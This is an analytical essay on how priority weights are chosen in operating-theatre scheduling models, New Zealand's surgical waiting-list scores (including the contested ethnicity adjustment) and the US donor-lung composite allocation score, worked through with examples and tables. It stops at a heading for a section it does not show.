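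MIT OpenCourseWare uses Mount Sinai to teach the kind of model that replaced the graph paper. Ten theatres open for eight hours on five days a week, which gives 50 blocks, or 400 hours. Each of five departments sets its own weekly target, and the computer maximizes

8x₁/t₁ + 8x₂/t₂ + … + 8x₅/t₅

where x₁ is the number of blocks that the first department receives and t₁ is its target in hours. Constraints limit how many blocks each department can have in a day and in a week.

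The formula has no visible weights, but dividing by the targets creates them. One block adds 8/19.9, or 0.40, to the total if it goes to oral surgery, and 8/189, or 0.04, if it goes to general surgery. With the figures on the slides, the best solution is as follows:

| Department | Target hours | Value of one block | Hours received | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral surgery | 19.9 | 0.40 | 16 | 80% |
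| Otolaryngology | 26.3 | 0.30 | 32 | 122% |
| Ophthalmology | 39.4 | 0.20 | 48 | 122% |
| Gynaecology | 117.4 | 0.07 | 120 | 102% |
| General surgery | 189.0 | 0.04 | 184 | 97% |

Oral surgery can't have more blocks because it has a team only on Tuesdays and Thursdays. The next three departments get every block their limits allow, and general surgery gets what is left. Moving one block from ophthalmology to general surgery would put both just above their targets, but the formula counts that as a loss. A department can also gain blocks by lowering its target. If general surgery halved its target, each of its blocks would count double, and it would take two blocks from gynaecology.

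Mount Sinai's real timetables may have avoided these oddities, because the hospital adjusted the computer's solution with a further procedure. *Mount Sinai Hospital Uses Integer Programming to Allocate Operating Room Time* reports that the hospital used the approach for several years and credited it with administrative savings and producing an equitable timetable quickly. Blake, Dexter and Donald (2002) also call this use of the method successful in *Operating room managers' use of integer programming for assigning block time*. *Kaiser Permanente Oakland Medical Center Optimizes Operating Room Block Schedule* reports that Kaiser Permanente, a US healthcare group, implemented a computed timetable for the hospital it opened in Oakland in July 2014.

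Other work at Mount Sinai addressed the conflict between the hospital's budget and its doctors' incomes. In *Goal programming in hospital case mix management*, Blake (2000) argued that earlier models had disappointed partly because they ignored the fact that a hospital has several decision makers, who may not be trying to maximize profit. Carter and Blake (2002) used goal programming to choose how many cases of each type physicians would treat, so that the hospital could break even while physicians kept their incomes. They put the goals in strict priority order and tested a scenario in which the province cut funding by 18 per cent over three years. Changing the mix of cases could satisfy both sides only for cuts of up to 11 per cent, and the full cut also required lower prices.

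### Doctors' time limits and measured health loss

Once a specialty has its sessions, it has to choose patients. Doctors at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, use their own judgment to give each patient a maximum waiting time. *Operating Room Scheduling*, a bachelor's thesis (de Jong, 2025), compares those limits with a measure of harm, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. Across the 72 conditions with estimates, each day of delay adds between 0.000185 and 0.0043 DALYs, or from about an hour and a half to a day and a half of lost healthy life.

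The main model minimizes the sum, over all patients, of

d × w + γ × s/m

where d is the patient's daily health loss, w is the number of days waited, m is the doctor's limit and s is the number of days beyond it. The weight γ sets how much lateness counts against health loss.

Suppose two patients have waited past their limits. The first loses 0.004 DALYs a day and had a limit of 60 days, while the second loses 0.001 a day and had a limit of 30. Another day's wait adds 0.004 + γ/60 to the total for the first patient and 0.001 + γ/30 for the second. The second patient therefore has priority if γ is above 0.18, even though each day of delay does that patient only a quarter as much harm.

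De Jong calculated this threshold for the conditions and limits in the hospital's data and found that it ranges from almost zero to about 3. The thesis adopts γ = 3 as a balanced compromise between health loss and lateness. But 3 is the top of the range, so when two patients are overdue, the one to whom doctors gave the shorter limit goes first in practically every case, regardless of measured health loss. For a patient with a 30-day limit, each late day adds 0.1 DALYs to the total, more than 20 times the worst daily health loss in the data.

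De Jong ran the model on patients from 2019, making a new schedule every two weeks. The table compares a very light penalty with the chosen one. Lateness is the sum of s/m, so a patient who waits twice the limit adds 1.

| Specialty | DALYs lost, γ = 0.01 | DALYs lost, γ = 3 | Lateness, γ = 0.01 | Lateness, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 136.8 | 139.7 | 65.5 | 17.2 |
| General surgery | 46.9 | 60.7 | 421.8 | 163.4 |
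| Cardiothoracic surgery | 29.6 | 36.0 | 1,027.2 | 199.2 |
| Gynaecology | 11.1 | 17.0 | 158.6 | 102.4 |
| Ear, nose and throat | 3.5 | 6.3 | 75.7 | 79.4 |

Keeping closer to the doctors' limits increases the health loss by about 2 per cent in cardiology, 29 per cent in general surgery and more than 50 per cent in gynaecology, so with a single γ for the whole hospital, patients in some specialties give up far more health than others. In ear, nose and throat surgery, both figures get worse, which a heavier penalty on lateness should not cause. De Jong acknowledges a mistake in the model or the code but did not find it, so all these totals are tentative, although the calculation for two patients doesn't depend on the code.

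Another version of the model minimizes the largest health loss that any one patient suffers. In cardiology, it cut the worst loss from 1.01 to 0.51 DALYs but raised the total from 139.7 to 151.3. De Jong thought this version was best suited to general use, and left the final setting of γ to future work with clinicians.

### Putting patients or staff first

In *Combining workload balance and patient priority maximisation in operating room planning*, Aringhieri, Duma and colleagues (2021) rank patients' and staff's interests in strict order instead of assigning them weights. They argue that a weighted sum works better for goals that share a unit, such as cost.

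Their patient goal adds up points for everyone on the schedule, with each patient's days waited multiplied by an urgency coefficient of 1, 2, 6, 12 or 45. The most urgent patients therefore accumulate as many points in 8 days as the least urgent do in 360. For staff, the model finds the specialty and day with the fewest occupied beds and maximizes that number, which evens out the work on the wards. Patients have an interest in this too. Aringhieri and colleagues cite research in which the odds of dying were 1.26 times as high in hospitals averaging eight patients per nurse as in those averaging four.

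The computer still has to maximize a single formula. When staff come first, that formula is the bed figure plus the patients' points, with the points multiplied by a number so small that they can only break ties. The published totals imply a multiplier of one millionth.

The researchers tried both orders on 80 realistic generated test cases, each covering five days of surgery. With staff first, the lowest number of occupied beds in any specialty on any day averaged 12.3, compared with 6.5 when patients came first. More surprisingly, the staff-first schedules also treated more people. In the cases with four specialties, each with 100 waiting patients and 20 beds, they averaged 166 operations and used 93 per cent of theatre time, compared with 149 operations and 74 per cent for the patient-first schedules. One reason is that urgent patients with short operations can fill the beds while theatre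 time is still free.

Aringhieri and colleagues conclude that balancing the workload also serves patients well, but that putting patients' priority first does not balance the workload. In four cases they traced the frontier between the two goals and found plans that did well on both. Their wider comparison counts patients, theatre time and beds but not priority points, so it can't show how many urgent patients were passed over for less urgent ones. The search that put workload balance first also ran about three times as long as the other and ended with an extra attempt to add patients, which may explain part of its lead.

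### Where the weights come from

In many theatre models, the modeller sets the weights. *Surgery Scheduling in Flexible Operating Rooms by using a Convex Surrogate Model* (2023) draws patients' weights at random, with the largest up to four times the smallest. *A Stochastic Programming Approach to Surgery Scheduling under Parallel Processing Principle* (2021) weights three kinds of lost time: idle time in theatres, idle time in the rooms where anaesthesia is started, and patients' waiting time. It gives two of these the same weight per minute and sets the third at a tenth, half, twice or ten times as much. Tests like these can show a hospital how different weights would change its schedule, but not which weights it should prefer.

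Most published models plausibly work this way, but nobody seems to have counted. Cabral's literature review sorts models by the decisions they cover, the types of patient, the scheduling strategy, and technical features such as objectives and uncertainty, but not by who supplied the weights. It concludes that few studies have led to use in real hospitals.

Cabral also ran five published models on waiting lists from the two Portuguese hospitals. One pair came from the same research team, which had built one version around administrators' goals and another around surgeons'. The results for a week at the Lisbon hospital, where 943 of 3,033 waiting patients were overdue, show how far apart the goals are:

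| Schedule | Patients | Overdue patients | Patients above the lowest priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own plan | 82 | 10 | 19 |
| Administrators' version | 93 | 76 | 30 |
| Surgeons' version | 109 | 0 | 0 |

The surgeons' version favours patients who joined the waiting list recently, because its designers expected this to match how surgeons actually choose. The hospital's plan tended to favour them too, although national rules put clinical priority first and time on the list second. Weights inferred from past decisions would have preserved that preference. The comparison with the hospital's plan is only rough, because the models used estimated operating times.

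No model was best on every indicator, and results changed with the data. Overdue patients made up 45 per cent of one model's schedule in Lisbon and 93 per cent in Évora. Cabral concluded that ranking the models would require rating scales for the indicators and weights between them, so choosing a model raises the same problem the models were meant to solve.

Elicited weights can still ignore the ranges of the objectives, as in AHP. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) describes an outpatient scheduling experiment in which AI agents, acting as stakeholders, rated the importance of patients' waiting, providers' idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. The researchers used these ratings as weights. The model divided waiting by 120 minutes and the other two by 60, but the agents' instructions did not mention these scales.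 If an agent gave all three the same rating, a minute of a provider's idle time would count as much as two minutes of a patient's waiting. The paper acknowledges that treating the ratings as weights is an assumption.

Surgeons can also resist weights that someone else has chosen. *A Bilevel Approach to Integrated Surgeon Scheduling and Surgery Planning* (2025) models a head surgeon who plans the schedule and individual surgeons with their own priorities among patients. If everyone has the same priorities, or the surgeons want to treat as many people as possible, the head surgeon gives up little to get a stable schedule. The sacrifice is largest when the surgeons' priorities differ from the head surgeon's.

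### Targets negotiated in Florence

At Meyer University Children's Hospital in Florence, managers negotiated the goals themselves. Cappanera and colleagues brought together the bed manager, the theatre manager and the medical director for an open discussion. After some negotiation, the three agreed on four targets for each two-week plan:

- Schedule at least 85 per cent of the patients whose deadlines fall within the two weeks, counting urgent patients more heavily.
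- Keep theatre use within 10 percentage points of 85 per cent, on average.
- Keep bed use within 5 percentage points of 85 per cent, on average.
- Schedule at least 240 operations.

The model is a goal programme that divides each deviation from a target by a figure taken from that target (15, 10, 5 or 240) before weighting it. With equal weights, missing the bed target by one percentage point counts as 1/5, and falling one operation short counts as 1/240. A point on beds therefore offsets 48 operations, a point on theatre use 24, and a point on deadlines 16. The managers had discussed only targets, but their targets also set these exchange rates. A stricter limit on bed use would have made each point of deviation from it count for more.

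The researchers did not ask the managers for weights. They tried 85 sets of them on 30 waiting lists from 2014 and 2015, and counted how many lists produced a plan that met each target. Some of the results were:

| Weights | Deadlines met | Theatre use met | Bed use met | 240 operations met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25 | 28 | 30 | 28 |
| 99% on deadlines | 27 | 26 | 27 | 25 |
| 99% on bed use | 25 | 29 | 30 | 29 |
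| 99% on number of operations | 24 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

None of the 85 sets of weights met the deadline target on all 30 lists. Patients close to their deadlines may need long operations or long stays, which are hard to fit in, while the other targets let the computer pick cases that fit easily. Putting almost all the weight on deadlines met the deadline target on only two more lists than equal weights did, and made every other target harder to meet. Putting almost all the weight on beds did at least as well as equal weights on every target, including the three given almost no weight. The computer had only 60 seconds for each plan, so differences of one or two lists may come from unfinished searches.

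A manager who saw this table could choose between plans that favour deadlines and plans that favour throughput without stating a weight. But the managers had set the targets before these results existed, and Cappanera and colleagues name nobody who spoke for surgeons, nurses or patients in the discussion. They report tests on past waiting lists but do not report that the hospital used the schedules.

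## New Zealand's surgical waiting lists: points for need, time and ethnicity

New Zealand's public hospitals once had no agreed criteria for putting patients on waiting lists for non-urgent surgery. A cardiologist quoted by the software company 1000minds complained that lobbying by referring doctors, letters from members of parliament and exaggerated symptoms pushed some patients ahead of those who waited quietly. In the 1990s the government set out to rank patients by points instead. Groups of doctors negotiated the weights, whereas in many models for scheduling operating theatres the modeller picks them.

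### From queues to points

The national health committee, a government advisory body, wanted hospitals to give patients booked dates and to prioritise those likely to benefit most. *The New Zealand priority criteria project. Part 1* (Hadorn and Holmes, 1997) describes how the committee and the regional health authorities produced points systems for heart bypasses, cataracts, hip and knee replacements, gallbladder removal and ear tubes.

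For each procedure, 20 to 30 clinicians first gave their views in a two-stage survey. A separate panel of two or three specialists from each of four regions and two general practitioners then chose the criteria and agreed on initial points. The project tried these points on patients and adjusted them. Barber, Hansen and colleagues (2011) explain in *Who's next?* that clinicians marked on a line how urgent each patient seemed, and the project used these marks to fine-tune the points. This pulled the points towards doctors' sense of urgency, which is different from the committee's stated aim of the greatest health gain for the money.

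The panels argued most about criteria that were not strictly clinical. Some members saw age as a rough guide to how much a patient would benefit, while others feared that using it would deny surgery to healthy older people. Only the bypass panel used age, reducing the points for longer life for patients aged 70 and over. Most clinicians wanted to give points to patients whose condition threatened their work, their independence or their care of dependants, but many were uneasy about this. The committee therefore held two public hearings with patients, doctors and a random sample of residents. The hearings were not conclusive, but observers from the committee and the health authorities took them as support for including these factors at a low weight.

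Many clinicians also wanted points for time spent waiting. The project left waiting time out, mainly because the points were meant to reflect benefit, but also because counting it would have put some less impaired patients ahead of more impaired ones. The same objection applies to the scores that Auckland's hospitals adopted 25 years later, in which waiting time outweighed everything else.

In May 1996 the health minister announced a fund of NZ$130 million to clear waiting lists, open only to services that used explicit criteria. Hadorn and Holmes (1997), in *The New Zealand priority criteria project. Part 2*, scored all 662 patients then waiting for a bypass and estimated what it would cost to treat everyone above each score. A hospital could use the points to decide whom to treat next, and a minister could also use them to see which patients a given budget would leave out.

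The points systems, known as clinical priority assessment criteria, went nationwide in 1998. Within a year, researchers were questioning the validity of the criteria for bypass, cataract and gallbladder surgery. A 2004 review for the Ministry of Health found that regions used the bypass points very differently, and critics considered the point values essentially arbitrary.

### PAPRIKA: weights from pairs of patients

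The ministry started again in 2004, using a method that Hansen and Ombler (2008) set out in *A new method for scoring additive multi-attribute value models*. They called it PAPRIKA, for "Potentially All Pairwise RanKings of all possible Alternatives". Clinicians first rank about a dozen detailed patient descriptions on their own, and the differences between their rankings often surprise them. They agree on a shared ranking, draft the criteria and consult patient groups. The software then asks them to choose between pairs of imaginary patients who differ on two criteria, as in this invented example:

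> Patient A has severe pain and a low risk of getting worse. Patient B has moderate pain and a high risk of getting worse. They are alike in every other way. Who should have surgery first?

Suppose there is a third criterion, whether the patient can work. The group chooses A, so severe pain must earn more points than high risk. The group then ranks a patient at high risk who can work ahead of one at low risk who can't, so high risk must earn more points than being unable to work. The software doesn't need to compare pain with work, because these two choices already imply that severe pain earns more points than being unable to work.

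These two answers rank all eight possible patients except for one pair. Either of the following sets of points fits them:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Severe pain | 4 | 4 |
| High risk of getting worse | 2 | 3 |
| Unable to work | 1 | 2 |
| Total for a patient with severe pain only | 4 | 4 |
| Total for a patient with the other two problems | 3 | 5 |

The patient in severe pain goes first under one set and second under the other. A question covering all three criteria would settle the order, but in the process Barber and colleagues describe, the group stops voting once it has answered every question about two criteria. The software then calculates the order in any case the answers leave open. There are usually fewer such cases when each criterion has more levels.

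For one version of the bypass points, clinicians answered 53 questions in 72 minutes. They were unanimous on 17 and settled the other 36 through discussion. Like a discrete choice experiment, the method avoids AHP's problem of missing ranges. It also prevents clinicians from contradicting themselves, because the software skips any question whose answer follows from earlier ones. But this means a careless early answer can decide later questions that nobody sees. Barber and colleagues suggest asking the questions again later as a check.

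By 2011, hospitals across the country were using points from this process for bypasses, joint replacements, cataracts and gynaecology. Patients helped set the points for cataracts and plastic surgery. Barber and colleagues report that clinicians and patient groups found the process acceptable, but Barber's team developed it and two of the team own the software.

### Benefit, geography and gaming

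Health New Zealand, which took over the country's public hospitals in 2022, later commissioned a review of waiting-list scores from an independently chaired panel. Its *Evaluation of two tools used for waitlist prioritisation for planned care* (2024) also gathers the evidence on the older clinical points. In one study, patients' scores were only weakly related to how much their health improved after surgery. Their level of impairment beforehand predicted the improvement much better. A pilot of a newer general surgery tool found no correlation between the priority score and patients' own reports of how their condition affected their lives.

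Districts set different score thresholds for the same operation, partly because their capacity differed, so a patient could qualify in one district and miss out in another. The Auditor-General's office also warned that the same score might not reflect the same level of need in different regions.

The evidence on gaming is mixed. A study of more than 5,000 scores from 16 general surgeons found that some of them gamed the system, and two other studies described surgeons who decided whether to operate and then chose a score to match. But a 2006 study of bypass patients found no sign that doctors had inflated the social points. In a 2004 survey, about half of surgeons said accuracy was a major influence on their scoring, and 13.5 per cent said the financial threshold was. Only a fifth thought the points were effective, and nearly three quarters preferred their own judgment.

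Most of this research dates from the first years of the points, so it is better evidence about the original weights than about those from PAPRIKA. But better weights would not have stopped a surgeon from making a decision first and then scoring the patient to match. When managers in the Southern district designed their own waiting-list score in 2022, they left out the clinical points because they thought doctors applied them inconsistently and could game them.

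### How Auckland added ethnicity

After the lockdowns of 2020, Auckland's hospitals tried several ways of shortening waits for Māori, the country's indigenous people, and for Pacific patients. One method moved them from the lowest priority band, P4, to the next, P3. *Proposed pro-equity prioritisation model for planned care* (Vykopal, 2022) reports that this put long-waiting patients from P4 ahead of Māori and Pacific patients already in P3. Another method added 30 days to their recorded wait, but this did little for those in P4 because new, more urgent patients kept being treated first.

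The urology department used points instead. Health New Zealand's *Equity Adjusted Risk Score* (2021) gives its scale, under which Māori and Pacific patients earned one extra point a day:

| Priority band | Points start on | Standard points per day | Māori and Pacific points per day | Days to reach 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (urgent) | Day 1 | 4 | 5 | 15 or 12 |
| P2 | Day 20 | 3 | 4 | 39 or 34 |
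| P3 | Day 50 | 2 | 3 | 79 or 69 |
| P4 (routine) | Day 100 | 1 | 2 | 159 or 129 |

The same extra point brought a Māori or Pacific patient forward by three days in the most urgent band and by thirty in the least urgent.

A later version, the Equity Adjustor Score, covered all of Auckland's surgical waiting lists from October 2022. Khokhar (2022), in *Equity Adjustor Implementation Guidelines*, gives the formula:

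score = starting points + (early days × early rate) + (later days × later rate) + (deprivation decile − 1)/50 × days waited + 20 if the patient lives outside Auckland

The deprivation decile runs from 1 for the least deprived areas to 10 for the most. Khokhar works through the score of a Māori patient in band P2 who lives outside Auckland in a decile 9 area and has waited 436 days:

| Part of the score | Calculation | Points |
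|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 160 |
| First 35 days | 35 × 1.6 | 56 |
| Next 401 days | 401 × 7 | 2,807 |
| Deprivation | 8/50 × 436 | 70 |
| Living outside Auckland | | 20 |
| Total | | 3,113 |

Waiting time accounts for 92 per cent of the total. Each day on the list adds 7 points, so living outside Auckland is worth less than three days of waiting, and living in one of the most deprived areas is worth about nine days for a patient who has waited a year.

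Ethnicity affects the score through the starting points and daily rates, which each department set by priority band and ethnic group, so it has no line of its own. In general surgery in December 2023, for example, P3 patients moved to the faster rate after 90 days if they were Māori or Pacific and after 110 if they were not. Health New Zealand's review panel concluded that the switch to the faster rate had the largest effect on a year's score, followed by ethnicity, while deprivation and location had very little. A Māori patient in one of Auckland's wealthiest areas scored almost as high as one in the poorest and most remote places.

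An analyst and a surgeon chose the first settings from experience and general impressions, then watched waiting times and adjusted the settings in response. The working group that planned the wider version had 20 members, including eight Māori health leads, but none was listed as a patient representative. The group gave Māori patients a larger adjustment than Pacific patients because of the health service's obligations under Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown.

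Booking staff contacted everyone above a threshold score, which depended on capacity. In Khokhar's example, 600 people are waiting and 100 can be booked, so the threshold is the score of the person in 100th place. Raising one group's points moves that threshold and can push someone else below it. Khokhar warned that in some departments no set of scores was likely to meet the recommended waiting times for everyone, and left the clinical directors to approve the compromise. The directors could also override the order. Health New Zealand's working paper *Pro-equity prioritisation* notes that final bookings often differed from the scores, partly because some patients could attend more easily than others, and that this could undo the adjustment.

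### The Southern district's version

Southern's managers built a similar score, but their weights gave a very different result. They intended time waited to make up 40 per cent of the score, deprivation 30, emergency visits or rural residence 20, and ethnicity 10. For a routine patient, whose target wait is 112 days, the points were as follows:

| Attribute | Points | Days of waiting worth the same |
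|---|---|---|
| Time waited | 0.4 × days ÷ 112 | |
| Deprivation | 0.3 to 3 | Up to 840 |
| Emergency visits or rural residence | 0 to 2 | Up to 560 |
| Māori or Pacific ethnicity | 0 or 1 | 280 |

A routine patient earns only 1.3 points for waiting a year. The managers had set the percentages without fixing a range for time, so the 40 per cent weight matched almost nobody's actual score. Southern and Auckland both took deprivation into account, but moving from the least to the most deprived decile was worth 756 days of routine waiting in Southern and about nine in the Auckland example.

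The first proposal had given ethnicity a weight of 40 per cent. In presentations to clinicians, the managers left the weights blank and filled them in on the spot, so doctors could see how each weight changed the list before accepting it. The managers settled on 10 per cent after finding that it already put two to three times as many Māori and Pacific people among the first 700 patients, and that other settings seemed disproportionate. But nobody had worked out how many Māori and Pacific patients should be near the top, so the managers judged what was disproportionate by impression.

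The score was optional, and staff mostly used it to choose among routine patients who had waited a similar time. They opened it 292 times in three months of 2023, and surgeons accounted for six of those.

### The argument over ethnicity

In 2022 Vykopal listed the risk that clinicians would oppose the Auckland scheme on principle, and rated it unlikely. In June 2023 the radio station Newstalk ZB reported that several surgeons were upset about the score. One said he was "disgusted", and the NZ Herald reported that others had called the policy medically indefensible. The opposition National and ACT parties promised to abolish it. Chris Hipkins, the Labour prime minister, said that Māori, Pacific, rural and poorer patients had waited too long, but he halted the rollout and asked for assurance that one form of discrimination had not replaced another.

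Supporters could point to large differences in health. Between 2009 and 2013, Māori were 60 per cent more likely than New Zealanders of European descent to die within 30 days of an operation under general anaesthetic. For planned admissions, the gap remained after researchers allowed for deprivation, age and clinical condition. In the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons' *Equity adjustor tool a step in the right direction*, the surgeon Maxine Ronald cited breast cancer research in which Māori women had the same survival in richer and poorer areas, while other women's survival varied with deprivation. If wealth does not protect Māori patients, points for deprivation alone will miss some of their disadvantage.

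These figures show unequal health, but they don't show that faster booking would fix it. A better argument for the score is that adjusting for ethnicity corrects for waiting time and need that are missing from the list. A hospital counts waiting time from the day it puts a patient on the surgical list. Māori have poorer access to family doctors and are more likely to wait longer for a first specialist appointment, so two patients with 100 days on the list may have been ill for very different lengths of time. The 2006 bypass study also found that Māori and Pacific patients had slightly higher clinical scores, but that this difference was not reflected in their final priority.

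National's health spokesman, Shane Reti, and its leader, Christopher Luxon, argued that only health need should count. ACT's leader, David Seymour, objected to treating people differently because of their ancestry. A need-only rule would also exclude time waited, which is not a measure of need but which few people propose ignoring. Their case is stronger for individual patients. Ethnicity is a proxy for delays that Māori patients face on average, but a particular Māori patient may have seen a specialist quickly, and a poor patient of European descent may have waited months for a referral. In Auckland, the second patient would have received almost no points for deprivation. If the problem is delay before listing, a hospital could count days from referral instead, although that would still miss people who never reached a doctor.

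Auckland's own figures also raise doubts about the size of the adjustment. In May 2020, the earliest month in the urology data, the average wait so far was:

| Band | Māori | Pacific | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 57 days | 118 days | 60 days |
| P4 | 103 days | 104 days | 100 days |

Only Pacific patients in P3 were clearly worse off, yet the later version gave Māori the larger adjustment. These waiting times don't justify that difference, although the treaty may. The figures cover only one department in one month and leave out people who had already had surgery. The same slides suggest that the ethnic gap in long waits among those people was widening by 2021.

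Under strict priority bands, a shortage of theatre time mostly lengthens the wait for the lowest band. The Auckland score let long-waiting patients overtake people in higher bands, and Vykopal warned that this could push high-priority patients to the limit of their recommended waits straight away. The designers intended no patient to overtake someone in a higher band who had waited equally long. But in urology, after 145 to 160 days, a Māori patient in P3 passed a P1 patient who was neither Māori nor Pacific. The panel noted that hospitals would have booked most P1 patients by then.

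### The review and the tool's withdrawal

The panel reported in March 2024, after National had come to power and Reti become health minister. It concluded that such an adjustment was legally and ethically justifiable, given the evidence of unequal care. New Zealand law allows measures that help groups disadvantaged by discrimination, provided they are rational and proportionate. Two ethicists who briefed the panel, Monique Jonas and Dana Wensley, went further and called an equity adjustor "ethically required".

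It was hard to judge whether the points were proportionate, because neither district had based them on data about how long each group waited. Auckland had also not recorded when or why it changed them. Staff in the northern region backed the tool but could not fully explain how it worked. The panel recommended estimating how ethnicity, deprivation, location, age and sex each affect the time from referral to surgery, and using the results to set the points. That would give the weights a factual basis, though someone would still have to decide how much of each gap to correct.

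The panel could not tell whether either tool had reduced inequality, because the hospitals had introduced other measures at the same time, such as staff who helped Māori and Pacific patients through the system. One widely used chart showed the longest P4 waits evening out across ethnic groups after the tool was introduced, but Auckland had only 35 patients in that band in July 2022. The panel also found no evidence of harm, but this is only mildly reassuring because neither district had collected data on it.

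The panel advised the districts to keep using the tools while improving them, but not to expand them until there was a national plan. Health New Zealand accepted everything except continued use. RNZ's *Health NZ drops tool that factored in ethnicity for waitlists* (2024) reports that the agency wanted "a fundamental relook", with Reti's support. Southern and Northland had already stopped using their tools, and Auckland went back to its earlier system. The panel had not been asked to test that system to the same standard, but it had found that Māori, Pacific, rural and poorer patients waited longer under it. In August 2024 Health New Zealand promised a new study of how to rank patients nationally, but had not decided whether to adopt another tool.

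## US donor lungs: building one score, 2018 to 2023

The committee that rewrote the rules for US donor lungs had more evidence than the New Zealand districts. It surveyed nearly 200 people and had ten sets of weights simulated on past patients before it voted. But the simulation contained a mistake, and the new rules at first gave some patients less access than the committee had intended.

In 2018 the OPTN set out to replace its rules for every organ with a single points total, the *composite allocation score*, starting with lungs. Staff from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which ran the OPTN under a federal contract, worked with the lung committee. Distances below are in nautical miles, which are about 15 per cent longer than ordinary miles.

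### Thirty-six classes and a 250-mile line

Under the old rules, a computer sorted the candidates for an adult donor's lungs into 36 classes by distance, blood type and age. The rules set six distance zones in strict priority order, starting with the area within 250 miles of the donor hospital (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021, *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*).

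Within each class, the computer ranked candidates aged 12 and over by their lung allocation score (LAS), which ran from 0 to 100. The LAS combined a patient's expected survival time over the next year without a transplant with their expected survival time over the year after one, and gave the first twice as much weight.

A candidate 251 miles from the donor with an LAS of 90, who was likely to die soon without a transplant, ranked behind a candidate inside the 250-mile circle with an LAS of 30. Within the same hospital, a candidate whose blood type was identical to the donor's also ranked ahead of one whose type was only compatible, even if the second was much sicker.

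### The weights inside the old rules

These rules had no explicit weight for distance. They ranked candidates by zone before considering anything else, and ignored distance within each zone. An analyst can still estimate an average weight for distance using revealed preference analysis, by treating the rankings that a computer produced from the policy as the preferences.

Stewart and colleagues took 6,466 rankings, known as match runs, that the computer had produced for 5,913 adult donors in 2018. Each listed about 400 candidates on average. The statistical model was a relative of the one used in discrete choice experiments. It treats the top candidate as chosen from the whole list, the second as chosen from everyone who is left, and so on, and finds the weights that best predict all these choices. For candidates aged 12 and over, the result was

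score = 0.040 × LAS − 0.007 × miles + 1.008 (identical blood type) or − 1.008 (compatible blood type)

Children under 12 lost a further 1.601 points, because adult lungs went to older candidates first. Stewart and colleagues apply the formula to two adults who share the donor's blood type:

| Candidate | LAS | Miles | Score | Old rank | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 200 | 2.000 − 1.400 + 1.008 = 1.608 | 1 | 2 |
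| B | 90 | 251 | 3.600 − 1.757 + 1.008 = 2.851 | 2 | 1 |

The old rules put A first because B is a mile outside the circle. The formula puts B first, because B's 40 extra LAS points add 1.6 and the 51 extra miles subtract only 0.36. It therefore approximates the old policy without its sharp boundaries, and it ordered roughly 90 per cent of candidate pairs the same way as the real rankings.

The coefficients determine the exchange rate between LAS and distance. A difference of 25 LAS points is worth 25 × 0.040 = 1 point, as is a distance of 1/0.007 = 143 miles. A candidate with an LAS of 45 would therefore rank ahead of one with an LAS of 70 who was 150 miles farther away. Stewart and colleagues caution that policymakers may never have intended such a trade-off.

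They also concluded that proximity was the most important attribute by far. They multiplied each coefficient by the full range of its attribute, and some candidates were 4,415 miles from the donor. The conclusion depends heavily on that range, as the same calculation with a limit of 500 miles shows:

| Attribute | Largest effect, up to 4,415 miles | Share of total | Largest effect, up to 500 miles | Share of total |
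|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 30.9 | 81% | 3.5 | 32% |
| LAS | 3.8 | 10% | 3.8 | 35% |
| Blood type | 2.0 | 5% | 2.0 | 18% |
| Under 12 | 1.6 | 4% | 1.6 | 15% |

Over 500 miles, distance matters about as much as the LAS. This range is more realistic, since 86 per cent of transplants fell within it in a later simulation of the old rules. The 500-mile calculation is still rough, because a line fitted only to nearby candidates would have a different slope. But UNOS staff told the committee that the old policy gave distance a weight of 81 per cent.

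### A survey with no miles in it

From August to October 2020, UNOS ran an AHP exercise in which people compared the attributes in pairs. Of the nearly 200 participants, 44 per cent worked at transplant hospitals and 31 per cent were patients, a group that included relatives and donors. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part, according to the OPTN (2020) minutes for 15 October. UNOS staff argued that informed participants mattered more than a large sample. The committee's members also did the exercise.

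Both groups gave distance, now called *placement efficiency*, far less weight than the old policy had: 9 per cent for the committee and 10 per cent for the wider group. Candidates under 18 got 26 and 22 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for age under the old rules. The 81 per cent assumed a range of 4,415 miles, while the questionnaire put no numbers on its comparisons, so these percentages are not really comparable. Exchange rates are a better guide, and UNOS staff calculated them for the committee:

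| | Old rules | Committee's answers | Wider group's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles that offset one LAS point | 5.7 | 243 | 184 |
| Miles that offset one day less to live without a transplant | 1.2 | 47 | 27 |
| Days of survival after a transplant that offset one day less to live without one | 2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

According to the OPTN (2020) minutes for 21 October, one member called the distance figures "unsettling" and would have answered differently if the questions had included numbers. UNOS had considered a discrete choice experiment, which would have included numbers, but staff believed that such experiments work less well with patients. The questionnaire also defined survival after a transplant as living for one year, which almost all recipients do. Several members said they would have answered differently about long-term survival, so their preference for urgency came partly from the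 definition.

The members then debated each pair of attributes and took informal polls. Several cited the "fair innings" principle when discussing children, which gives priority to people who have had fewer years of life. One was comfortable with giving a lung to a 14-year-old instead of a 50-year-old, even if the 50-year-old would live longer with it. Another asked how a hospital could justify choosing a 17-year-old over a 19-year-old who was close to death. Thirteen of the 15 who voted put access for under-18s ahead of medical urgency.

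During the discussion of distance, one member recalled that a transplant team from his hospital had died in a plane crash. Even so, 14 of 16 members put urgency ahead of placement efficiency. Two days later, another member proposed leaving the weight on distance unchanged for the time being. Others worried that small programmes could not afford to fly farther for organs, and the chair said that higher costs might close some of them and reduce the number of transplants. According to the OPTN (2020) minutes for 23 October, UNOS staff replied that the committee could give placement efficiency a weight of 80 per cent.

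That would not have preserved the old trade-off, because the 80 per cent applied to a straight-line scale over 4,415 miles and the committee was about to adopt a curve. The new scale deducted nothing within driving distance, dropped by 15 per cent where teams have to fly, and then fell most steeply at around 1,500 miles.

When the members repeated the AHP exercise, the weight on distance fell again, from 9 to 6 per cent, and the weight on under-18s rose from 26 to 31 per cent. Seeing the exchange rates had unsettled at least one member, but the group did not move back towards the old policy.

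### From the survey to the adopted weights

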